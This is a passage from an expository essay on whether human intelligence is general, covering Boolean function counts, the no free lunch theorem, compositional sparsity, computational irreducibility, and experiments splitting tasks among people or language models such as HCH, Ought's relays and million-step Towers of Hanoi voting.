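A machine with twice the brain's storage, or 6.4 × 10¹⁵ bits, would have 2^(3.2 × 10¹⁵) times as many possible arrangements as the brain, and could represent up to that many times as many functions. The brain looks vanishingly small by comparison, but so would the machine next to another with twice its storage. Much smaller differences in storage also produce enormous ratios. If one person's brain had one per cent more connections than another's, it would have 2^(3.2 × 10¹³) times as many arrangements, but nobody would conclude that the person with fewer connections was incapable of nearly everything the other could do.

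Counting gates gives a similar result. Jukna describes a theorem by the mathematician Timothy Chow that allowing a few more gates for each input bit multiplies the number of functions circuits can compute by at least a constant factor. Each further increase of this size multiplies the number again. The count is so sensitive to circuit size that almost any two minds look incomparable by this measure.

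To judge whether humans are general, we would need to compare the problems they can solve with the ones that are feasibly solvable. Hardly any Boolean functions are feasible, so humans' share of all Boolean functions would be practically zero whether they could solve every feasible problem or only one in a billion. We therefore can't use LeCun's count to tell these two cases apart.

Counting only the functions that some physical machine could compute wouldn't help much. A machine with a huge memory can store long lists of random answers, and each list is a different function. These lists would far outnumber all the other functions in the count, including those of mathematics and engineering. Any useful measure of generality has to give some problems more weight than others, perhaps according to how often they arise or how much depends on solving them.

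### The no free lunch theorem

The same question about weighting comes up in machine learning. Suppose a learner must identify an unknown Boolean function of two bits, and has seen the correct answers for 00, 01 and 10. Whatever those answers were, two of the sixteen possible functions fit them, one that gives 0 for 11 and one that gives 1. If all sixteen are equally likely, the learner has a 50 per cent chance of getting the last answer right, whatever method it uses.

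This is a small case of the no free lunch theorem. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) presents the general version for classification. If every possible function is equally likely, the cases a learner has seen give it no information about the cases it hasn't, so no algorithm does better than chance on new ones.

Goldfeder and colleagues use the theorem to argue that true generality is unattainable. They also argue that a system that divides finite energy among infinitely many tasks has almost none for each. Hassabis conceded a version of this point when he said that finite systems need some specialisation. But the theorem implies that, averaged over every possible function, a physicist, a chimpanzee and a coin toss would do equally well on new cases. So the theorem gives no reason to think that some other kind of mind could do better than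 a human.

The main reply is that functions in our world aren't all equally likely. Lattimore and Hutter point out that under the theorem's assumption, a sky that has been blue for a thousand years is as likely to be green tomorrow as blue. They propose giving simpler functions more weight, measuring simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces something. A very short program can produce a string of a million 1s, but a record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has no program much shorter than the record itself.

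Lattimore and Hutter prove that some algorithms beat chance on average under this weighting, though they admit that this result is extremely weak. They then describe an algorithm that always chooses the simplest function consistent with the answers it has been given. It makes few mistakes on any problem with enough structure if it is given a good sample of answers. No computer can run the algorithm exactly, because no program can find the shortest description of every object, but ordinary compression software is a rough substitute.

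Experiments can test whether real problems have this kind of structure. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2024), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, used trained neural networks to compress the correct answers in a range of standard datasets. This worked for most of the datasets, sometimes by a large margin. By contrast, the probability of shortening a random string by even 100 bits is less than one in 10²⁹.

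Goldblum and colleagues also took tables of data from unrelated fields, including clicks on web pages and airline delays, rearranged them as images, and trained neural networks designed for computer vision on them. The tables contained no shapes or edges, but the networks still learned patterns that worked on new examples. The researchers could derive mathematical guarantees of this from how far the networks could be compressed. They conclude that real problems in very different fields share a good deal of structure, so one learner can handle many of them.

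This supports Hassabis more than LeCun. If a network designed for pictures can predict flight delays, it is less surprising that a brain shaped by hunting and gathering can do algebra. Physics may be part of the explanation. Yampolskiy quotes research by the physicist Max Tegmark and others, who argue that neural networks work well because the laws of nature tend to produce simple patterns, such as things mostly affecting their neighbours. Many useful functions may also be compositionally sparse, meaning they consist of a moderate number of parts that each depend on only a few variables.

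However, people collected these datasets because they expected to find patterns in them, so problems whose structure humans can't see would rarely end up in a standard dataset. Yampolskiy makes a similar complaint about research on intelligence in general, which he compares to a drunkard's search for his keys under a street lamp because the light is better there.

A problem can also have a simple structure that is very hard to find. A good cipher's output comes from a short program but looks like noise to anyone without the key. LeCun's shuffled optic nerve is a milder case. Describing the shuffle completely takes about 18.5 million bits, or 2.3 megabytes, roughly the size of a photograph. The shuffled world therefore has hardly more Kolmogorov complexity than the ordinary one, but it might be almost impossible for a human visual system to learn. So even if nearly all the problems worth solving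 are simple in this sense, humans may be badly suited to some of them.

### Lists of things humans cannot do

Yampolskiy defines an agent as general if it can learn anything that any other agent can learn. A single ability that another agent can learn and humans can't is then enough to show that humans are not general, and he offers several. Machines can estimate what someone's face looks like from a recording of their voice, recover a password from the sound of typing, and use a light bulb or a hard drive as a microphone. They can also predict a person's age, gender and smoking status from a photograph of the back of the eye. He believes that people can't do any of this without computers and are unlikely to be able to learn.

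His definition is so demanding that it almost settles the question by itself. If one machine has more memory than another, it can learn a list of random numbers too long for the other, so the other isn't general either. By this standard, a physical agent is general only if it can match every other one. Humans would fail even if they could solve every problem anybody cared about.

The examples also mix several kinds of limitation. Turning a light bulb into a microphone requires an instrument that detects tiny changes in light, so people fail at it for much the same reason that they can't smell what a dog smells. Yampolskiy also quotes the AI researcher François Chollet, whose examples include multiplying ten-digit numbers. Like 317 × 913, that is hard only without paper. People designed the instruments and programs in all these cases, so a defender of universality who counts tools as part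 of human ability can accept the whole list.

Other items are harder to explain by limits of memory or the senses. People can see photographs of the back of the eye clearly, so their difficulty is in recognizing the pattern. Chollet mentions another case, based on the travelling salesman problem. People are fairly good at finding a short route through a set of points on a page, but when researchers asked them to find the longest route, they did worse than a very simple rule, which is to always go to the farthest remaining point. The two tasks look almost the same on paper, and the second doesn't obviously require extra memory or special senses. Humans seem to have a knack for finding short routes that doesn't carry over to finding long ones.

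These examples are more useful than LeCun's count because they concern feasible problems, and they are good evidence that difficulty for humans differs from difficulty for machines. But they don't show what share of feasible problems humans can solve. A list of ten human failures is compatible with a total of ten or ten trillion, and it includes only tasks that people noticed and thought worth building a machine to do.

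Yampolskiy also suggests that an AI combining today's best programs would already outperform any human, averaged over all possible problems. He thinks the no free lunch theorem wouldn't apply to it, because it could choose a different algorithm for each problem. But the theorem does apply, because the rule for choosing is part of the algorithm. When every function is equally likely, the whole combination does no better than chance on new cases. His claim might be true of an average over problems that actually arise, but then he would have to say which problems those are.

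He recognises that it is difficult to prove that humans can't learn something, so he proposes estimating how long an average person would need to work through a task. If the answer is more than 120 years, a generous human lifespan, and a computer can finish in seconds, he considers the task beyond any human.

But the test measures only one method of doing a task. Someone who adds up all the whole numbers from 1 to ten billion, at one a second without stopping, will need about 317 years, so by Yampolskiy's test the task is impossible for humans. Yet a schoolchild who knows the formula can multiply ten billion by ten billion and one, halve the result, and get 50,000,000,005,000,000,000 in a minute or two. To show that a task is out of reach, one would have to prove that it has no such shortcut, and mathematicians have rarely done that for any particular problem.

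## Whether every solvable problem breaks into small steps

Any problem that an ordinary computer can solve efficiently breaks down into tiny steps, and the proof is short. This doesn't settle whether solvable problems break down into human-sized steps, because people also need the steps to be few and meaningful, and they need a way to find them.

### The compositional sparsity theorem

Poggio and Fraser (2024), in *Compositional Sparsity of Learnable Functions*, use the theorem to explain why neural networks learn so well. They call a function of *d* variables compositionally sparse if it can be built from simpler functions that each depend on only a few variables, however large *d* becomes. The number of simpler functions must also grow no faster than some fixed power of *d*, such as *d*² or *d*³.

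According to the theorem, every efficiently computable Boolean function is compositionally sparse. A function is efficiently computable if a Turing machine can compute it in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length. The theorem also covers functions of ordinary numbers, as long as a small change in the input never causes a disproportionately large change in the output.

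Danhofer, D'Ascenzo and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, restate the theorem and prove it by turning the machine's program into a circuit. Poggio (2025), in *Efficient Turing Computability, Compositionally Sparse DAGs, and Neural Approximation*, describes the main step as unrolling the machine, which works roughly like this:

1. Write out the machine's strip of squares as it is at the start, and again after every step, with each row under the last.
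2. The machine changes only the square it is reading, and it moves one square at a time. What happens at any square therefore depends only on that square and its two neighbours in the row above.
3. Put a small circuit at each place in the grid to work out the new contents from those three squares. A machine that runs for 1,000 steps can move at most 1,000 squares in either direction, so the grid has about two million places.
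4. Break up any gate with many inputs. A gate that tests whether twelve bits are all 1, for example, becomes eleven gates with two inputs each.

Every gate now takes only a few bits as input, and the number of gates is at most roughly the square of the running time. Danhofer and colleagues use a construction with fewer gates, whose number grows only slightly faster than the running time.

Every program for Turing's machine already consists of small steps, because he modeled the machine on a clerk who can see only a few symbols at a time. The theorem adds a limit on how many gates the circuit needs. Shannon showed that for almost every function, the number of gates needed grows exponentially with the number of inputs, so only a tiny minority of functions can be computed efficiently.

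The parity function can be computed in small steps. The parity of a string of bits is 1 if the string contains an odd number of 1s, and 0 otherwise. A circuit can compute it with gates that produce a 1 when their two inputs differ and a 0 when they match. For the string 10110010, four gates, one for each pair of bits, produce 1, 0, 0 and 1. Two more gates combine these results into 1 and 1, and a final gate produces 0, which is correct because the string has four 1s. The circuit has seven gates in three layers.

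The alternative is a flat formula that lists every case in which the answer is 1. Changing any single bit changes the parity, so each case must specify all eight bits and covers only one string. Half of the 256 possible strings have an odd number of 1s, so the formula has 128 terms. For a hundred bits, the layered circuit needs 99 gates and the flat formula needs about 6 × 10²⁹ terms. Poggio, Mhaskar and colleagues (2016) report in *Why and When Can Deep* that deep neural networks can likewise represent parity with exponentially fewer units than shallow ones.

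The savings can be just as large for functions of ordinary numbers. In *A Perspective*, Poggio (2026) considers a function of 1,000 variables that a network must approximate to within 0.1. If the network can't exploit any structure in the function, it may need about 10¹⁰⁰⁰ adjustable numbers. If the function is a tree of 999 parts with two inputs each, the same formula gives about 100 for each part, or roughly 100,000 altogether.

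Poggio and Fraser also claim the converse, that every computable function that is compositionally sparse is efficiently computable. This needs an extra condition, because a small circuit can exist without anyone having a quick way to find it. For example, a numbered list of yes-or-no questions that quickly become very hard defines a function whose output is the answer to question *n* whenever its input has *n* bits. For any given *n*, a circuit that always outputs the same bit computes this function, but finding the right bit requires answering the question. Poggio mentions the problem of generating the circuits and sets it aside as inessential to his argument, but it matters a great deal to anyone who wants to use the steps.

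### Steps that people cannot use

Parity is an ideal case for the decomposition claim. It needs few gates, each does something a child could do, and every intermediate result has a meaning (whether this part of the string has an odd number of 1s). The theorem guarantees only that the steps are small, not that there are few of them or that their results are meaningful.

One function can also have many decompositions. A schoolchild gets 317 × 913 by adding three rows of partial products. Someone with a table of squares could look up the squares of half the numbers' sum (615) and half their difference (298), then subtract: 378,225 − 88,804 = 289,421. A computer chip multiplies the numbers in binary using many gates, and most of the gates' outputs would mean nothing to the person who asked the question.

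Danhofer and colleagues say that nobody knows which decomposition a neural network will learn when several are available, or whether people could control the choice. Sometimes the network learns one that people recognise. Danhofer and colleagues cite research by Jack Lindsey and others, who studied how the language model Claude 3.5 Haiku completed a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas. The model first worked out internally that Dallas is in Texas, and then that the capital of Texas is Austin. This is encouraging, but the question has two obvious steps, so it is one of the easiest places to find a human-like decomposition.

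Poggio argues that any function an AI model computes must have a compositionally sparse form, even if it isn't visible in the trained network. He also predicts that engineers should be able to remove most of the connections from certain layers of a language model without much loss. Experiments can test this prediction, but it doesn't follow from the theorem, because a layer in which every unit is connected to every input already breaks down into additions and multiplications of two numbers at a time. The theorem would hold even if the network needed all its connections, and the steps it guarantees might be only the meaningless sums a clerk would do to run the network by hand.

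A problem can also break into small steps but need far too many of them for a person to work through. Computer scientists call a program that takes *n*² steps efficient, but on a picture with a million pixels that means a trillion steps. Long chains of reasoning are also hard to check. In some arguments, every step looks right, but one is wrong and nobody can find it.

The theorem also covers only what ordinary computers can do efficiently, while the decomposition claim covers any physically possible system. A large quantum computer could find the prime factors of a number hundreds of digits long, and nobody knows an efficient way to do this on an ordinary computer. Its program also consists of small steps, each acting on one or two quantum bits. But a complete description of the state of 300 quantum bits generally takes about 2³⁰⁰ numbers, more than there are atoms in the observable universe,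 so nobody could write down the intermediate results and follow a particular calculation on paper. People could still understand why the method works, since a person invented it, and they could check the answer by multiplying the factors.

### Finding the steps

Even when a short, simple sequence of steps exists, finding it may be infeasible. Ciphers are a clear example. The Advanced Encryption Standard, which protects much of the internet's traffic, scrambles sixteen characters at a time. It swaps characters using a table, shifts the rows of a four-by-four grid, mixes the columns, and combines the result with part of a secret key. It repeats these steps ten times with small variations. A patient person could do this by hand, and anyone with the key can reverse every step to recover the message.

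Without the key, the obvious method is to try every possible key. The cipher's shortest keys are 128 bits long, which gives about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possibilities. A machine that tested 10¹⁵ keys a second would take about five million billion years on average to find the right one. Cryptographers believe that no method is fast enough to be practical, although nobody has proved this.

Ciphers are a reason to doubt that people can always discover how to break a problem into small steps, but they are poor evidence that other minds would do better. As far as anyone knows, an alien with a much better brain would also need the key. Breaking a cipher without the key isn't a counterexample to the claim about small steps either, because that claim covers only problems that can feasibly be solved.

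Danhofer and colleagues describe a similar limit on learning. In 1986, Oded Goldreich, Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali proved that if one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse, then no efficient method can learn certain families of fairly small circuits from examples of inputs and outputs. A learner could see as many examples as it had time to read and still be unable to predict new ones. Compositional sparsity therefore guarantees that a function has a compact form, but not that anyone can learn the function from examples.

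This result covers the worst cases, and many structured functions are much easier. Danhofer and colleagues give the example of staircase functions, in which each complicated pattern extends a simpler one. A learner can discover that one variable matters, then that a second matters in combination with it, and so on. If only the most complicated pattern affects the answer, the learner has no simpler pattern to start from.

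Herbert Simon's *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962) describes a safe with ten dials, each with a hundred settings. A burglar who tries combinations at random will need about 5 × 10¹⁹ attempts on average, or 1.6 trillion years at one attempt a second. If the safe is faulty and each dial clicks at the right setting, the burglar can solve one dial at a time, which takes about 500 attempts on average, or a little over eight minutes. A good cipher has no equivalent of the click, because a key with one wrong bit gives a result that looks as random as the result of any other wrong key.

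A better method can sometimes make a problem easy even when there is no feedback on partial progress. Suppose the answer to a problem is the parity of eight particular bits out of a thousand, and a learner has to find those eight. There are about 2.4 × 10¹⁹ possible sets, and seeing any seven of the right bits doesn't help the learner guess the answer. But each example gives an equation about which bits matter, and a little over a thousand examples are usually enough to solve for all of them with school algebra. If some of the examples contain errors, no known method is nearly as fast. So a problem that looks like a hopeless search can become easy when someone finds the right idea, and its difficulty before then is a poor guide to how hard it will be for a mind that already has the idea.

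Teaching can also reveal the intermediate steps. According to Danhofer and colleagues, a learner can master any efficiently computable function if it gets examples of every small function in one of that function's decompositions. They suspect this is why language models do better on hard questions when they write out intermediate steps. But somebody has to know the steps before teaching them, and Poggio and Fraser think discovering such decompositions may be the main challenge in machine learning.

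Poggio and Fraser connect this to the mathematician Timothy Gowers's question about proofs. Deciding whether a statement has a proof of a given length is an NP-complete problem, meaning it is as hard as any problem whose solutions are quick to check. Most computer scientists believe no efficient method can solve all such problems. Mathematicians find proofs anyway, and Gowers thinks the statements that interest them must have some property that makes their proofs much easier to find. Poggio and Fraser suggest the property involves sparsity, because each statement in a human proof usually follows from a few earlier ones.

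Sparsity can't be the whole answer, because in a standard system of logic each line of every proof, interesting or not, follows from one or two earlier lines. Poggio and Fraser offer sparsity only as a necessary condition. Mathematicians might also lose interest in questions they can't make progress on, in which case proofs are easy to find partly because of the questions mathematicians choose.

### Typical problems or visible ones

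Simon thought that complex systems usually consist of parts within parts. He called these systems nearly decomposable. *Chapter 8*, a set of university notes on his work, defines this as having weak but not negligible interactions between subsystems. His example was a well-insulated building in which thick walls separate the rooms and thin partitions divide each room into cubicles. If the temperatures start uneven, the cubicles in a room soon reach nearly the same temperature, while differences between rooms last much longer. Someone studying one room for an hour can therefore ignore the others, and someone studying the whole building for a week can treat each room as having a single temperature.

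To explain why such systems might be common, Simon told a story about two watchmakers, Hora and Tempus, whose watches have 1,000 parts each. Customers keep telephoning, and whenever a watchmaker answers, the unfinished assembly he is holding falls apart. Tempus builds each watch in one go. Hora builds units of ten parts that hold together on their own, joins ten of these into a larger unit, and joins ten of the larger units into a watch.

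Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance of an interruption each time either man adds a part. Tempus finishes about 43 watches per million attempts. Hora has to complete 111 assemblies for each watch, but each attempt at an assembly succeeds about nine times in ten, and he loses only a few parts when one fails. Simon estimated that Tempus would take about 4,000 times as long as Hora to make a watch. That estimate counts only the work each man loses to interruptions. Including the assemblies Hora finishes lowers it to about 2,000.

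Simon concluded that complex things evolve much faster if they can form from stable parts, so we should expect many of them to be built that way. Atoms, molecules, cells and organs fit this description. But his argument depends on stable parts being available, and it concerns how things form rather than how easily people can understand them. Evolution doesn't keep a system's functions separate just because that would make them easier to study, and many genes affect several traits at once.

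Simon also remarked that important systems without a hierarchy "may to a considerable extent escape our observation and understanding" (quoted in Athenarium's *Stacking dolls, hierarchies, and complex systems*). People might understand the world because it is made of separable parts, or it might only look that way because they overlook the parts of it that are not. *Chapter 8* calls this a chicken-and-egg problem.

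Poggio and colleagues consider both possibilities. Physical things seem to affect mostly their neighbours at one scale after another, and clouds, river networks and snowflakes have similar patterns at several scales. That would make decomposable problems common whether or not humans existed, but the researchers admit that nobody has turned this into a rigorous argument. They also distinguish between a picture having parts within parts and a question about the picture having them. Whether a photograph contains a car may depend on edges, then corners, then wheels, while another question about the same photograph might have no such structure.

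They conjecture instead that the wiring of the human cortex imposes this structure. Each neuron receives signals from only a small fraction of the others, so the brain may favour problems it can solve by combining small groups of signals, and language may reflect the same preference. If they are right, a mind with different wiring might worry about different problems. Both this explanation and the one from physics could be true, since a brain that evolved in a world of local interactions might well have come to reflect them.

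Poggio later suggested that emotions, drives and the regulation of the body may depend on processes too tightly coupled to have an efficient decomposition. That would make them harder to reproduce on a computer than language and reasoning, even though language and reasoning seem more sophisticated. But a process can be too tightly coupled for people to understand and still be efficient to simulate. He gives no evidence that simulating an emotion would take exponentially long, and brains produce emotions in seconds using cells that mostly affect only the cells they connect with.

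Problems that nobody selected for being understandable would be better evidence about whether every solvable problem breaks into small steps. More examples of problems that people have managed to break down won't settle the question, because people would choose the examples.

### Steps that nobody can skip

In the early 1980s, Stephen Wolfram studied a family of 256 simple programs. Each begins with a row of black and white squares and produces new rows underneath. The colour of each new square depends only on the three nearest squares in the row above. Because he looked at all 256 programs, he couldn't leave out the ones that made no sense to him. Starting from a single black square, most of them produce simple patterns, but a few produce patterns that look random.

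In the program called rule 90, a new square is black if exactly one of the squares above left and above right is black. This produces a pattern of nested triangles that matches the odd numbers in Pascal's triangle, so a person can find the colour of any square without working through all the rows above it. For a square in the millionth row, they can compare two binary numbers of at most twenty digits, which takes about a minute.

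Rule 30 is only slightly more complicated. A new square is black if either the square above left is black or at least one of the squares directly above and above right is black, but not both. Starting from one black square, the second row has three black squares, and the third has two black, then two white, then one black. A child could continue the pattern, but the squares down the middle look like a series of coin tosses, and Wolfram has used them to generate random numbers.

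Wolfram calls a process like this computationally irreducible, meaning that no method can predict the outcome much faster than running the process. Finding the color of the middle square a million rows down by applying the rule directly means working out about half a trillion other squares. A computer can do this easily, but a person filling in one square a second without stopping would need about 16,000 years. Each step is trivial to follow, but there is no shorter explanation of why that square is black.

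If no shortcut exists, this problem is a counterexample to the claim that every feasibly solvable problem can be broken down in a way humans can understand. It is weaker evidence against the claim that most can. It also does not support the idea that cleverer minds could solve problems of a different kind, because they would have to go through the same steps and could only do them faster.

Irreducibility is hard to prove, because a pattern that looks random may have a shortcut that nobody has noticed. The digits of π look random, but people know quick ways to compute them. In 2019 Wolfram offered a prize for settling whether finding the *n*th square in the middle column of rule 30 always takes at least about *n* steps. Even a proof that it does wouldn't rule out a method much faster than running the rule directly, which takes about *n*²/2 steps.

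People also may not need the exact outcome. For example, about half the squares in the middle column seem to be black, which is enough for someone who only wants to know the proportion. Whether people can understand an irreducible process depends on whether they are asking about its details or about an overall property that follows a simpler rule.

Wolfram calls shortcuts of this kind pockets, and he thinks human concepts are a tiny fraction of the possible ones. He is partly right, but comparing the number of human words with the number of possible concepts has the same weakness as LeCun's count of Boolean functions. Nearly all possible concepts are arbitrary lists that would be useless to any mind, and a machine with a million concepts would also cover almost none of them.

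Counting words also underestimates what people can think, because people combine words into phrases and invent new terms. The roughly 30,000 common words that Wolfram counts can form about 2.4 × 10²² strings of five words, and even if only one in a trillion expressed a useful idea, that would still leave 24 billion ideas. A better test would be to look for concepts that make prediction easier for some other system but that people cannot learn even with good teaching. The concepts inside neural networks are candidates, but people may still be able to learn them even if they are hard to name.

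## Experiments that split hard tasks among people or models

Anything that a computer can do efficiently breaks into small steps, but people also have to find steps they can use. The factored cognition hypothesis is that people can solve complex intellectual problems by repeatedly splitting them into smaller, self-contained ones. A subproblem is self-contained if someone can solve it without knowing anything about the larger problem, so a person helping with a hard physics question might never find out that it was about physics. Researchers have tested the hypothesis by dividing hard tasks among many workers who each do a short piece.

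When people divide up a job, they usually share some knowledge of the whole project. An engineer who designs a battery for an electric car knows it is for a car and can ask colleagues how heavy it may be. Some AI safety researchers hope to do without that shared knowledge, because they could then build a powerful system out of many short pieces of work, each simple enough for a person to check.

### A person who can consult copies of themselves

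Paul Christiano's *Humans Consulting HCH* (2018) describes an idealised version of splitting a task among people. Hugh has a machine that answers any question exactly as Hugh would if he had the same machine. He can therefore consult a copy of himself, who can consult another copy, and so on. Christiano calls this HCH, short for "Humans Consulting HCH".

A reader asked how the process ends. If Hugh passes on every question unchanged, nobody does any work and the process never ends. Another reader suggested that Hugh should answer the questions he can and split the others. Asked to prove a theorem, he might see that he could prove it using three simpler results, and ask his copies to prove each one. They would do the same until they reached results they could prove immediately, then pass the proofs back up the tree.

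Christiano also conjectured that people above some threshold of ability could in principle reach any answer when arranged like this. *Towards formalizing universality* addresses the closely related question of whether large enough teams of humans can carry out arbitrarily complicated reasoning, or whether some reasoning works but is beyond human understanding.

If the copies only have to carry out the reasoning, the threshold is very low. Suppose Hugh wants to know what a Turing machine will have on a certain square after 1,000 steps. That depends only on the square and its two neighbours one step earlier, so he can ask his copies three short questions, and they can do the same for the step before. The tree needs about 10⁴⁷⁷ copies, but they ask only about a million different questions because separate branches repeat the same work. As in Searle's Chinese room, the copies can produce the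 right answer without anybody understanding it.

Another reader asked what a limited version could do, with ten levels of people who each think for one day and ask the level below ten questions. Such a tree would have about 1.1 billion people doing a total of three million years of work. Christiano guessed that it could get roughly from "no calculus to general relativity", at least if people could pass on references to material without copying it out. He added that most people were less optimistic. The reader objected that a day isn't long enough to become fluent even in calculus, and asked what a typical day inside the tree would look like, but nobody in the discussion described one.

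That objection is serious because somebody near the top has to write questions about curved space, and whoever receives them has one day to learn what they mean and split them further. Adding people at the bottom of the tree won't help if the people near the top can't understand their own questions.

### Programming in ten-minute turns

Ought, a non-profit research organisation that studied factored cognition, ran a similar experiment with real people between September and November 2018, led by Ben Goldhaber. Programmers worked in relay on problems from Project Euler, a website of mathematical puzzles. One problem asks how many ways there are to write 100 as a sum of at least two positive whole numbers (there are 190,569,291). Each player had ten minutes to add to a shared document and a shared program, and then someone who had never seen the work took over.

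The 103 volunteers started 40 problems and solved four, in 48 hours of total work. The organisers estimated that one of their players, working alone, would need between 20 and 90 minutes for a problem. The relays spent an average of only 72 minutes on each problem, and only 25 of the problems had more than five players, so some of the relays might have succeeded if they had continued. The organisers made no rigorous comparison with people working alone, and concluded only that relay is probably less efficient when the players are inexperienced.

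The main difficulty was catching up on earlier players' work. One player remembers opening ten-page documents that listed everything earlier players had tried but gave no clear next step. Sometimes reading the problem and the notes took the whole ten minutes. The longest relay went through 41 players, or nearly seven hours of work, and probably failed because of a single wrong line. The puzzle concerned numbers that contain all ten digits, and the program didn't record the first digit as used. A player has to understand both what the code does and what it should do to find a bug like that, which is hard in ten minutes.

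The same player made the most progress when somebody had picked out a self-contained job. For example, one problem needed a fast test for prime numbers, which a programmer could write in ten minutes without understanding the rest. But somebody had to understand the problem well enough to see that such a test would help. Everyone in the relay could also read the original problem, so in that respect the relay was an easier test than the factored cognition hypothesis requires. In 2019 Ought moved on to software that arranged questions in a tree and showed each person only one of them.

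Splitting work among strangers has worked better for editing. In 2010 Michael Bernstein and colleagues presented Soylent, a word-processor add-on that sends text to paid workers online. Some mark passages that could be shorter, others rewrite those passages, and a third group votes on the rewrites. This works because people can usually shorten a sentence after reading only the paragraph around it. But they can't tell from one paragraph whether a long report contradicts itself, since the two conflicting sentences may be forty pages apart.

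Better notes would help, but they can't convey everything. In an experiment on how people hand down ways of using a tool, passing on a theory of how the tool worked could make the next person do worse. The researchers suspected that people with a theory stopped experimenting too early.

Experts also know many things that they only think of when something prompts them. A programmer may say that Python code runs the same on Windows and Mac, then see a file path and remember that it doesn't always. One critic compares factored cognition to giving a report at a meeting and leaving. Someone who stays might sit silently for an hour, then speak up when a colleague suggests an idea that failed last week. Replacing that person with written answers would require knowing in advance which questions to ask.

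### What makes a good way of splitting a problem

A writer on the online forum LessWrong proposed that a subproblem is useful if the part of its solution that matters for the larger problem is short. By this measure, the best way to split a problem is the one that hides the most complexity. A chess player who thinks about a position for an hour may come away with dozens of impressions she can't summarise. If she instead works out whether one bishop move is any good, she may only have to remember that it is terrible. A company that needs 900,000 lines of code can divide them among three teams if each team needs only a brief description of what the others' parts do.

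A commenter offered a counterexample. Suppose the task is to work out two long strings of bits, compare them place by place, and write a 1 wherever they differ. The natural approach is to give each string to a different worker. Each worker's result is as long as the final answer, so the split scores badly on the measure, even though combining the results is trivial. The commenter suggested judging a split by the total work needed to solve the problem that way, including writing out the questions and any duplicated work.

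The writer replied that one worker could produce the first half of the final answer and the other the second half, so each result would be half as long. But if working out half a string takes as much effort as working out all of it, both workers will have to work out both strings, and the total work doubles. Total work therefore seems the better measure.

The time players spend catching up on earlier work also helps to explain Ought's results. Suppose a problem needs 40 minutes of useful work, and each player spends eight of their ten minutes catching up. The relay then takes 20 players and 200 minutes. If catching up takes all ten minutes, the relay never finishes, however many players join. Short turns can therefore make a problem impossible for a team even if each of its members could solve it alone in an hour.

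The effort needed to find a good split is harder to estimate. The forum writer admits that people often don't know how to divide up a subject until they have thought about it a lot. Another commenter gives the example of a pizza chain that wants customers to order from their phones. The chain can easily see that it needs an iPhone app, an Android app and a link to its ordering system, but it won't know in advance how large each part will be. If the Android team ignores the iPhone team's work, it will also have to repeat much of the design.

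### A million moves without a mistake

Researchers can run a language model as many times as they like, so they can divide work much more finely among models than among people. In 2021, OpenAI trained a version of its model GPT-3 to summarise books by summarising short passages, then summarising the summaries, and so on. The results matched the quality of human summaries for about 5 per cent of the books, and many of the others read like lists of events. A model summarising one chapter of a detective novel may leave out an open window that matters at the end, because it has no access to the later chapters. Newer models can process a whole book at once, so the experiment is now mostly of historical interest.

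Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, went much further with the Towers of Hanoi puzzle. The player has to move a stack of disks of different sizes from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. Each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves, and 20 disks need 1,048,575. In earlier tests, the best models usually succeeded with up to five or six disks but failed almost completely with more.

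The researchers asked a model for one move at a time instead of the whole solution. Each request contained a general strategy, the current position and the previous move. The model replied with the next move and the resulting position, both of which went into the next request.

This isn't enough on its own, because one mistake in a million moves ruins the result. If a model gets one move in a thousand wrong, its chance of completing the puzzle is about 1 in 10⁴⁵⁶. The researchers therefore put each request to the model several times, until one answer was a fixed number of votes ahead of every other. If a model gives the right answer with probability *p*, and the wrong answers are all the same, the right one wins with this probability, where *k* is the required lead:

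1 / (1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)ᵏ)

At an error rate of one in a thousand moves, requiring a two-vote lead at every move gives a 35 per cent chance of completing the puzzle, and requiring a three-vote lead gives 99.9 per cent. The required lead grows very slowly as the task gets longer. But the cost rises steeply if each request covers many moves, because two long answers rarely match exactly. At the same error rate, asking for 10,000 moves at a time would cost more than 10,000 times as much as asking for one at a time.

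The formula assumes that mistakes are independent. Voting won't help much if a model tends to make the same mistake whenever it sees a certain position. Meyerson and colleagues discarded very long or badly formatted replies because they found that these were often signs of confusion. They used a small, cheap model, GPT-4.1 mini, and required a lead of three votes to accept a move. It completed all 1,048,575 moves without an error, though one move took 18 rounds of voting.

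This shows that a long calculation can be made reliable by dividing it into tiny steps and checking each one. It is much weaker evidence that people or models can find the steps themselves. Mathematicians already knew the best solution to the puzzle, and the researchers put a strategy in every request. With an even number of disks, for instance, a player can alternate between moving the smallest disk one peg along, always in the same direction, and making the only legal move that doesn't involve it. A person following this rule at one move a second could finish in about twelve days.

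People can also understand the solution without following a million moves. To move 20 disks, a person moves the top 19 to the spare peg, moves the largest disk to the target peg, and then moves the 19 on top of it. The same method moves the 19, and so on down to a single disk. Towers of Hanoi is therefore one of the most favourable cases for the claim that solvable problems have human-sized steps.

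Voting is also less useful when the difficult part is having the right idea. Suppose a model picks a good approach 40 per cent of the time and the same bad one the other 60 per cent. If voting continues until one approach leads by three votes, the good one wins only 23 per cent of the time, which is worse than a single attempt. Answers to open-ended questions rarely match word for word, so somebody has to decide which ones count as the same.

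Meyerson and colleagues make a similar distinction between insight and execution, and say they tested only execution. In preliminary experiments, they had models propose ways to split a problem and vote on them. They report promising results on multiplying large numbers, but schools already teach a way to split that problem. They leave open whether some important problems have no suitable decomposition, or have one that would take too much computing to find. A language model's work always breaks down into the basic operations of a computer chip, but the researchers hope that most tasks also have larger steps that can be described in words.

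*LEAD* (2026) again tests models on puzzles with known solutions, Towers of Hanoi and Checkers Jumping. In Checkers Jumping, a player swaps two groups of *n* pieces on a single row by sliding and jumping them, which takes (*n* + 1)² − 1 moves, or 120 with ten pieces on each side. One method gives the model only the current position and asks for a single move. The model doesn't need a record of earlier moves because the position contains all the relevant information. A scientist would do much worse knowing only the current state of a laboratory and not which experiments had failed.

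### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

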